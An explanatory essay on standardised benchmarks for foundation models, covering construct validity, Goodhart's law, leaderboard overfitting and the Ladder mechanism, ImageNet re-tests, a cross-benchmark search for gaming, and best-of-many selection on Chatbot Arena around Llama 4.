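# Standardised benchmarks for foundation models, and why chasing scores weakens claims of reliability

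## What a benchmark score is and what a reliability claim needs

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run models on the same tasks and compare their scores. Much of this testing now involves foundation models. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021). It covers any model that learns from broad data, usually without human labels, and that developers can adapt to many tasks. A language model, for instance, learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in enormous amounts of text. BERT and GPT-3 were early examples, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent one. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself. Companies build products on it, and any flaw in the model passes into all of them.

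Testing a general-purpose model is harder than testing a system with one job. A search engine's operators can test it on queries sampled from their own logs, but a general-purpose model has no typical workload to sample. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, liken it to a general-purpose computer chip, whose makers cannot know in advance who will run which programs on it, or with what budget. They add that chip buyers wanted one credible number to settle which machine to buy, rather than a long review. Benchmark scores meet the same demand for AI models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that chief executives now quote these scores to shareholders.

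### From one question to a place on a leaderboard

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. An invented example in the same style is "A bakery fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" The reference answer is 18. Getting from that question to a published score takes several stages, and somebody makes a choice at each one.

A benchmark holds only a sample of the possible items, so its builders have to choose which to include. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that builders wrote items by hand, took them from human exams, reused older benchmarks or had a language model generate them. About one benchmark in six drew at least some of its items at random from a defined range of tasks. How the items are chosen limits what the score can represent. For example, if the questions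 come from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

A harness, meaning the software and its settings, then runs the model on each item and scores the result. For the bakery question, it places the text in a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to put the final answer on a separate line, limits the length of the reply, and stores what comes back. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. To test one, the harness must also supply the tools and a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment in which the agent can act. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI measurement institutes, lists the design of this scaffolding and the configuration of the sandbox among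 the extra questions that agent tests raise.

If the model replies with two lines of working and the number 18, the scorer picks out the 18 and compares it with the reference answer. This rule, called exact match, is the most common, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it at least in part. For a coding item, the scorer typically runs the model's program against a set of tests. Some tasks, such as writing a summary, have no single right answer, so the builders may use a second language model to grade the reply (17.1% of benchmarks) or have people grade it (13.0%).

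The harness repeats all this for every item and averages the marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the result as an empirical error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its reference answer and n is the number of items. The penalty for a mismatch is ℓ, which under exact match is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly has an empirical error of 0.1, usually reported as 90% accuracy.

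*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two readings of that 90%. Benchmark accuracy is performance on only these 1,000 questions, while generalised accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, including bakery problems that aren't in the benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions that together allow an evaluator to estimate generalised accuracy from benchmark accuracy. The questions must be independent of the model, which normally rules out training on them; they must be independent draws from a single population; and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes sufficient, but they make the estimate less certain.

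Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a classical benchmark as having four parts: a defined problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a leaderboard that publicly ranks models by score. Developers of foundation models train them on huge collections of web text instead of a training portion that all competitors share, so outsiders usually do not know what a model was trained on.

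### Where shared tests came from

Benchmarks began with computer buyers, who ran the same program on several machines to see which one suited them (*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, 2021). AI researchers adopted the idea because funders had stopped believing them. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a substantial part of an artificial visual system. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), Kenneth Church, a graduate student during the boom of the late 1970s, recalls that researchers declared their problems solved at the end of each grant and then proposed something more ambitious. He calls this a pyramid system that ended in a bust. Before he wrote an early paper on labelling words by part of speech, colleagues told him that the problem was already solved, along with the whole of syntax.

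Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, enlisted NIST to create shared datasets for a speech-recognition programme that began in 1986, and he judged success by performance on them. One of these datasets, TIMIT, contained 6,300 recorded utterances, ten from each of 630 speakers, divided into training and test portions. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) quotes Church's verdict that the programme could win funding because it was "glamour-and-deceit-proof". It also quotes his recollection that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM worked in a similar way, and the method became known as the Common Task Framework. It combines public data, one defined problem, and scoring on data that the competitors have not seen.

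Accounts differ on how DARPA's first speech benchmark affected funding. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), it hurt the field by showing that state-of-the-art AI could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long AI winter. Church, who worked in the area at the time, says the winter came before the tests and credits them with restarting funding. The two accounts may describe effects on different groups, since a test that exposed the weakness of the hand-built systems of the day was good news for people who worked with statistics.

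The most famous case is the ImageNet image-recognition competition, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and tested how well programs could sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, which turned much of the field towards deep learning. The lowest reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Once language models could attempt almost any written task, test builders made benchmarks that span many tasks. One of the best known is MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

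These tests made comparison easy and frequent. They also gave newcomers a clear goal and the data to pursue it, which, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024), lowered the barriers to entry and helped the field grow. Outsiders gained a way to check claims of success, which Church's generation had lacked. In biology, the protein-structure models that won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024 had outperformed their rivals on CASP, a shared test that dates from 1994. Hardt defends benchmarks mainly for the rankings they produce, which have carried over from one dataset to another better than the scores themselves.

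### What the score stands for

The people who built GSM8K wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning and used word problems as a proxy. Social scientists call such a target a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts reasoning, which has to be inferred, with a person's height, which can be measured directly with a tape. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon being studied.

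One way to check construct validity is to compare several tests. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. The scores should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. Such agreement is evidence but not proof, because tests that share a flaw can also agree. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented some evidence of construct validity.

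Benchmark chasing means directing training, model selection or reporting at a higher score rather than at the ability the score is meant to measure. The practice is older than foundation models. In the 1980s, chip makers advertised their results on Dhrystone, a short program used to test speed. John Mashey, an engineer who helped found the successor benchmark SPEC, recalled marketing staff asking designers for an extra instruction that would "do Dhrystone really well". Such an instruction would raise the Dhrystone score but do little for customers' own programs. Church and Alonso, who retell the story, complain of "SOTA-chasing" (SOTA is short for "state of the art") on AI leaderboards.

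Efforts to raise a score are not chasing in this sense if they also improve the underlying ability. The speech researchers who tested themselves every hour wanted better numbers, and speech recognition improved. A higher score alone does not show whether the ability has improved too.

### What a reliability claim has to state

A buyer usually wants to know something further, namely whether the system will do its job day after day. NIST, in its AI Risk Management Framework, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard: the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. (Psychologists use the same word for the repeatability of a test score. That is a separate matter, and "score precision" is a clearer name for it.)

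Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it states what counts as a failure, under which operating conditions the claim holds, and what evidence supports it.

Suppose a chain of bakeries wants to use a model that scores 90% on word problems to place its flour orders. A wrong quantity is plainly a failure. So, presumably, is a correct order sent without the manager's approval, or one that exposed a customer's personal details. Pan and colleagues insist that a definition of failure include such unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results. They go further than many buyers would, counting a right answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, and counting it as a success when a system detects that information is missing and refers the case to a person. An exact-match scorer would mark the first case correct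 and the second wrong. A bakery might reasonably decide not to care how the model reached the right quantity, but it has to say so before anyone can count the failures.

The operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools, hardware and limits under which the system is meant to work. Pan and colleagues also want them to cover expected changes over time and any hostile behaviour the system may meet. The conditions include tools and surroundings because a failure can arise from how parts interact, even when each part seems to work. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and makes the wrong repair.

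Evidence for a reliability claim comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident records afterwards. It goes out of date when the system changes. If the bakery switches to a new model, rewrites the prompt or connects a different stock database, somebody has to retest whatever the change affects.

A complete claim, with invented figures, might be that from March to June, on orders typed by branch managers and with the current stock database, the assistant ordered a wrong quantity or acted without approval at most once in 2,000 orders, according to the logs of 40,000 orders. The benchmark behind a claim such as "scores 90% on word problems" also defines failure (a wrong final number) and sets conditions (those of the harness), but neither is the bakery's. Pan and colleagues therefore treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability that does not quantify the reliability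 claim.

### The chain from a score to reliance

A score can still help justify relying on a model, provided that each step from the score to that conclusion is supported. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of this argument as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and a set of assumptions A together yield an inference I. The further the conclusion goes beyond the test, the more assumptions A must include. They also cite the testing theorist Michael Kane, who compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, since one weak step can undermine the conclusion even when the others are sound.

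For the bakery, the argument works only if the 90% score reflects general skill at arithmetic reasoning, beyond the particular questions tested. This requires sound sampling, questions that were not in the model's training data, and construct validity.

A reliability claim also needs evidence that the model's ability carries over to actual use. A model that reasons well about trays and rolls in a clearly written exam question must also do so when a manager types half a sentence and the figures come from a database.

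An average score also doesn't show how dependable a model is. Two models can both average 90%, one because it always fails on the same tenth of the questions, the other because it gets any given question right nine times in ten. A bakery could learn to keep certain orders away from the first model, but the second might fail on any order. Even when users know how a model fails, they still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, since a rate that is tolerable when ordering flour may be too high when ordering medicines.

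The sections that follow test these links, beginning with what happens between score and ability once developers work to raise the score.

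## Why a score says less once people work to raise it

Developers have become good at raising benchmark scores, whether or not the abilities being measured improve as much. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that the field has a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful new benchmarks.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

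### Four ways for score and ability to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. In benchmarking, the score is the proxy for the ability being tested. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which often act together. Its examples come from schools, wind gauges and snake-catching, but each mechanism has a counterpart in benchmarking.

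Regressional Goodhart arises because an imperfect proxy always reflects other things besides the goal, so choosing the highest value of the proxy also selects for those other things. The model at the top of a leaderboard is probably good, but its score is probably also due in part to luck or to quirks that happened to suit the test. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

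In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds above its design limit. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key have a similar effect. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 97%. Below 97%, a higher score generally means more ability, but a model can reach 99% only by reproducing some of the wrong answers.

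Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy without affecting the goal, as a teacher does by altering marks. Changing the prompt can do this to a benchmark score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, shifted models' MMLU scores by 18 to 29 percentage points just by changing the character that separates the sample questions in the prompt. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Marks on two related tests may both rise, but they are likely to become less correlated, because differences in test-taking skill were part of the reason they were correlated. Training a language model on the multiple-choice exam format could have the same effect.

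Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Buyers who choose a model by its score give developers a similar incentive. Some developers respond by privately testing many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and publishing only the best result. The chip makers who wanted a special instruction for Dhrystone were also responding to this kind of incentive.

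### What a ten-point lead is worth

A small model with invented numbers shows how much the regressional effect alone can matter. Suppose that every score is the sum of two parts:

score = A + B

A is transferable ability, which would show up on any good test of the same skill. B is benchmark-specific gain, meaning whatever raises the score on this test and no other. Suppose also that A and B are independent and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) across models, with standard deviations of 4 points for A and 3 for B. Their variances are then 16 and 9, so the variance of the scores is 25, and ability accounts for 16/25 of it. If one model leads another by 10 points, the best estimate of its lead in ability is

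16/25 × 10 = 6.4 points.

The remaining 3.6 points are benchmark-specific gain.

Now suppose that developers start working to raise their scores, some much harder than others, and the standard deviation of B rises to 6. Its variance becomes 36, so the same 10-point lead implies a lead in ability of only 16/52 × 10, or about 3.1 points. The chance that the leader is more able falls from about 97% to about 74%.

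Chasing scores makes a lead less informative when B varies between models. If chasing added exactly five points to every model, all the scores would be too high, but a 10-point lead would mean what it meant before. The spread of ability matters as well. If B keeps its original standard deviation of 3 but the standard deviation of ability falls from 4 to 2, a 10-point lead again implies an expected difference in ability of about 3.1 points. A gap between two closely matched frontier models is therefore weaker evidence of a difference in ability than the same gap in a mixed field.

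*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics shows how much to discount a score. In this example the discount is the same for all models, so the top scorer is still the best bet. But to apply the discount, a buyer has to know the spreads of A and B, and nobody observes A and B separately.

The example is also fairly mild because it uses a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the severity of the problem depends on how common very large gaps between the goal and the measure are. When the distribution of gaps has a long tail, pushing the measure too far can become useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form). A handful of models trained on the answers could give a leaderboard such a tail, and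 those models would then have most of the highest scores.

Treating effort spent on the benchmark as independent of general ability is also a simplification. That effort may reduce general ability, which would make a lead even weaker evidence of general ability, or it may improve both ability and the score.

### How scores leak the test

Developers can raise their score on a test without seeing its answers if they can take it repeatedly. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives participants the test items but withholds the answers. Participants submit predictions and get back a score, which Kaggle computes on one portion of the test for a public leaderboard. Kaggle uses the rest only for the final ranking.

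Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that leaderboard feedback can be used to raise a score without getting better at the task. They set up a test with 12,000 yes-or-no answers, 4,000 of which counted for the public leaderboard. Their simulated participant submitted lists of random guesses, kept those that scored above 50%, and combined them by majority vote. Each list it kept had a slight advantage on the 4,000 scored answers, and the vote added these advantages together. By a rough calculation, 500 random lists are enough to bring the public score to about 58%. On the other 8,000 answers, the combined list did no better than chance.

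Real developers keep the changes that raise a score and drop the rest. This is a milder form of the same selection, though they don't submit random guesses.

The usual statistical guarantees fail here because they hold only when nobody has used earlier scores to choose the models. If somebody fixes 1,000 models in advance and tests each on 10,000 items, a standard bound ensures with 95% confidence that every score is within about 2.3 points of the model's true accuracy. For a single model, the same bound gives 1.4 points, so testing many models adds little possible error when the choices are independent of the test. When each submission may depend on earlier scores, the possible error of a Kaggle-style leaderboard grows much faster, roughly as √(k/n) for k submissions and n test items.

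Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, releases less information. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. It also rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 80%, a submission that gets 80.4% right is reported as 80%, and one that gets 81.6% right is reported as 82%. Participants can therefore no longer learn from small fluctuations. After k submissions to a test of n items, however participants choose them, the error stays within the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), so it grows slowly as submissions increase.

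An organiser may not know what margin to set, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that derives it from the data. A new submission must beat the old one by more than the standard error of the difference between them. This version showed only a small bias under the random-guess attack. They also reran 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, with a few statistically insignificant swaps among the top ten. Because that contest had shown little overfitting, the rerun shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it resists abuse comes from the simulated attack.

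*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later added randomness to the mechanism and improved the error bound's dependence on test size from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. Halving the bound now takes fewer than six times as many test items, rather than eight times as many.

A participant with several accounts can get round part of the Ladder's protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also requires an organiser who keeps the answers secret, so it cannot protect a benchmark whose answers anyone can download.

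### Re-testing the heavily used benchmarks

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few public test sets for almost ten years, and many suspected that the reported progress was partly an illusion. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image sources and the instructions for labellers.

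Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. By one measure, the loss was equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop in accuracy. Chance was too small an effect to explain it, since a test of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. Developers might have adapted their models to the old test images, or the new images might have been harder despite the researchers' care. To distinguish between these two causes, they compared models from different years. Later models had been through more tuning on the old test, so adaptation should have made their gains smaller on the new one. Instead, each point of improvement on the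 old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the order of the models hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original levels.

The comparison looks less favourable to the newer models when it uses error rates. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while a much weaker model, which used a method older than modern neural networks, saw its error rate less than double, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The stable ranking of the models is therefore stronger evidence than the growing gains.

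In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that part of the ImageNet drop came from the replication itself. The replication had used human judgements to match the quality of new images to that of old ones, which introduced a bias. After they corrected it, only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5, so reuse of the test can account for little of the drop.

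Kaggle offered a cleaner experiment, because it had usually split each test at random into public and private portions. Any systematic gap between a submission's two scores is therefore a sign of adaptation to the public portion. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the largest of which drew more than 35,000 submissions. In nearly all of these, submissions that improved on the public portion improved about equally on the private one.

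Roelofs and colleagues saw some signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point. Five contests had larger gaps, but all five had obvious defects. One used a non-random split, another drew all its data from seven people, and the other three had a public or private test portion of 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

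Blum and Hardt had already suggested why the harm might stay small. If researchers use a test only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best, their practice is close to the Ladder algorithm, and they learn little about the test data.

These results come from classifiers whose developers mostly trained on a supplied dataset, and the Kaggle contestants could not see the test answers. Developers of foundation models, however, can often download a benchmark with its answers, and the answers may already be in the web text they train on (a problem called contamination). The re-tests are therefore evidence against the idea that reuse alone ruins a benchmark, but they do not establish how much chasing scores distorts the results of language models.

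### Why rankings can outlast scores

Hardt, the co-author of the Ladder, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers in the ImageNet years broke the statisticians' rule of locking test sets away and the field advanced anyway. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks are valuable for ranking models, because the rankings carry over between datasets even when accuracy figures do not.

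His evidence includes other datasets as well as newly collected copies of the same test. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and their ImageNet ranking transfers well to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures designed to differ from ImageNet in as many ways as possible except size. When they retrained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

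The two-part example suggests one reason. Competitors in the ImageNet era generally trained on the same data and tuned their models on the same test, so their benchmark-specific gains may have been similar. A gain that all the models share inflates their scores without changing their ranking.

Hardt expects language-model benchmarks to be less stable. One reason is that the models don't share common training data, so some can be far better prepared for a test than others. He compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder than a stronger one. In terms of the example, the spread of B has grown. He suggests training every model on the same material for the task before testing it, so that all of them are equally prepared.

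*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a version of this remedy that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and needs no separate set of training examples. Before this training, the models ranked differently on two benchmarks of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA. After every model had trained for the test task, the two rankings agreed much more closely, so uneven preparation seems to explain a good part of the original disagreement. The adjusted ranking shows which model does best after equal preparation, which is useful to a researcher comparing training methods or a company that plans to train the model further. A company that will use the model exactly as released may care more about the unadjusted ranking.

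Hardt's other reason applies to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. This is like an election in which each task's ranking counts as a vote, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has shown that no method of combining rankings is perfect. The more the tasks differ, the more the combined ranking can depend on irrelevant changes.

Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model P comes first, first and second, and its only rival, Q, comes second, second and first, so P leads. Then two weaker models enter. They finish behind both P and Q on the first two tasks but between Q and P on the third, which moves P down to fourth on that task. P's average place is now 2 and Q's is about 1.7, so Q leads, although neither model has changed. Averaging raw scores would avoid this reversal, but then the task on which scores vary most would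 affect the ranking most.

Hardt also expects problems with tests that rely on graders. As models become more capable than the people who evaluate them, developers want to use other models as graders, but these favour answers like their own. Statistical methods can correct this bias using some human marks. However, when the model being tested is at least as good as the grader, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks. Quanta Magazine reported in October 2026 that Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but repairable.

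### A search for gaming across benchmarks

If developers of language models chase some benchmarks and ignore others, their models should look better on the ones they chase. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for such a difference. The researchers, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, which also funded the work, had collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They placed all of them on one scale with the formula

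score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α governs how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

A single capability number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Most of the differences between models are therefore common to many tests, as one would expect if the scores largely reflect transferable ability. However, the models range widely in strength, which makes their scores easier to predict than those of models of similar strength. The capability number would also reflect any general skill at taking tests.

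Ho and colleagues found a few exceptions to the pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The researchers read this as weak evidence that the two companies aim at different skills. A model that specialises in coding is more useful to a buyer who wants code, so such an exception does not by itself indicate gaming.

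To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight AI laboratories had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the two groups similar in difficulty, which left nine with the label and ten without. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. Because the scale has no natural zero, they put one benchmark in both groups to link the two estimates, and they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

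Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that laboratories report, which is between two and three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark, and measured the gap each time. On average, about 22% of the random splits gave a gap at least as large, so the result is not statistically significant.

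The result is some evidence that laboratories' favourite benchmarks do not inflate capability estimates by a year or more, but it cannot exclude a moderate effect. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, the observed gap would have needed to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the analysis could easily miss a smaller bias, and the observed gap was in the direction that gaming would produce.

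The "optimized-for" label is also crude. If one laboratory reports a score on a benchmark, the label applies to that benchmark for every model, including those whose developers ignored it. A laboratory can also train towards a benchmark without publishing its score. Both errors blur the two groups of benchmarks and so shrink any difference between them. Training that raises scores on many tests of a similar style would raise scores in both groups, so the comparison would not detect it. Restricting the comparison to recent benchmarks was sensible, but it excluded MMLU and GSM8K, which developers had been reporting for years.

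Finally, the method tests for an average effect across many models, so one developer tuning one model to one leaderboard would barely change the result. Ho and colleagues had also tried to exclude models that were heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, since these would have distorted their estimates of general capability. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it removed some of the most likely cases of gaming before the search began.

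## Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can test several versions of a model and report only the highest score, which raises its published result without improving any of them. Much of the gain can be luck, even when the tests are fair and the reported scores are accurate.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company has ten versions of a chatbot, all equally good, each with a true rating of 1,200. It measures each version's rating with a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the measured ratings fall between 1,190 and 1,210. Each measurement is right on average. But the company publishes only the highest of the ten, which is about 1,215 on average because it probably belongs to a version that got lucky.

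If N equally good versions have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected highest score is

μ + σ · c(N)

where μ is the true rating, σ is the standard error and c(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of c(N) is 0.56 for two versions, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 therefore reads about 20 points too high, and the best of 50 only two or three points more than that. Most of the inflation comes from the first few attempts. An ordinary error bar doesn't correct it, because the bar is drawn around the lucky score.

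In practice the versions also differ in quality, so testing many of them helps the company find a better one. Suppose their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same size as the measurement error. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the best of ten scores about 22 points above the average version. Half of that lead is real, so the company has found a version about 11 points better than average but advertises it as 22 points better. Much of the argument over Chatbot Arena is about how much of such a lead is real and how much is measurement error.

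### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and now calls itself Arena, shows a visitor replies to the same prompt from two anonymous models and asks which is better. Each of these contests is called a battle. Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents, so the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

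P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If model A has strength 3 and model B has strength 1, A should win three-quarters of their battles. If model C has strength 0.5, A should beat C six times in seven, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena publishes the strengths as ratings on a logarithmic scale like the one used in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles, and a 20-point lead means winning about 53%.

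Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, list the assumptions behind these ratings. A chain of battles must link every model to every other, the battles must involve similar tasks, and the votes must be an unbiased sample of each model's performance. Publishing only the best variant breaks the last assumption, because that variant was chosen partly for votes that happened to go well.

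### Twenty-seven versions before Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, entered the leaderboard in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled the entry as an experimental version, but many users assumed it was the model they could download, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. They soon noticed that the public version lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled replies. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The Decoder reported that the operators released more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the public version, which scored much worse.

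*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month. It drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta variants were on the site's separate leaderboard for images. These counts are estimates because models sometimes misidentify their makers, and the three months of collection happened to include the launch of Llama 4.

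Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing their model less often than its rivals. Their stake is a reason to check their interpretation carefully, but much of the evidence comes from public data that others can check.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The error margins were about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable, but a developer could still gain by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored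 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be because voters preferred one version.

The paper is less convincing on how much the gain grows when many variants are tested. One of its summaries gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Even a 50-point gain from 20 variants would require their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Sampling error after thousands of votes is far smaller, so most of that gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

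### Who gets the data

Testing more variants privately also gives a developer more data, because a developer that serves its own model sees every prompt that Arena's visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones. Arena also chose some models for battles much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

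Past prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of this data by training a 7-billion-parameter model three times for the same number of steps, with data from Arena battles making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mixture. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, and had GPT-4o judge each reply against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

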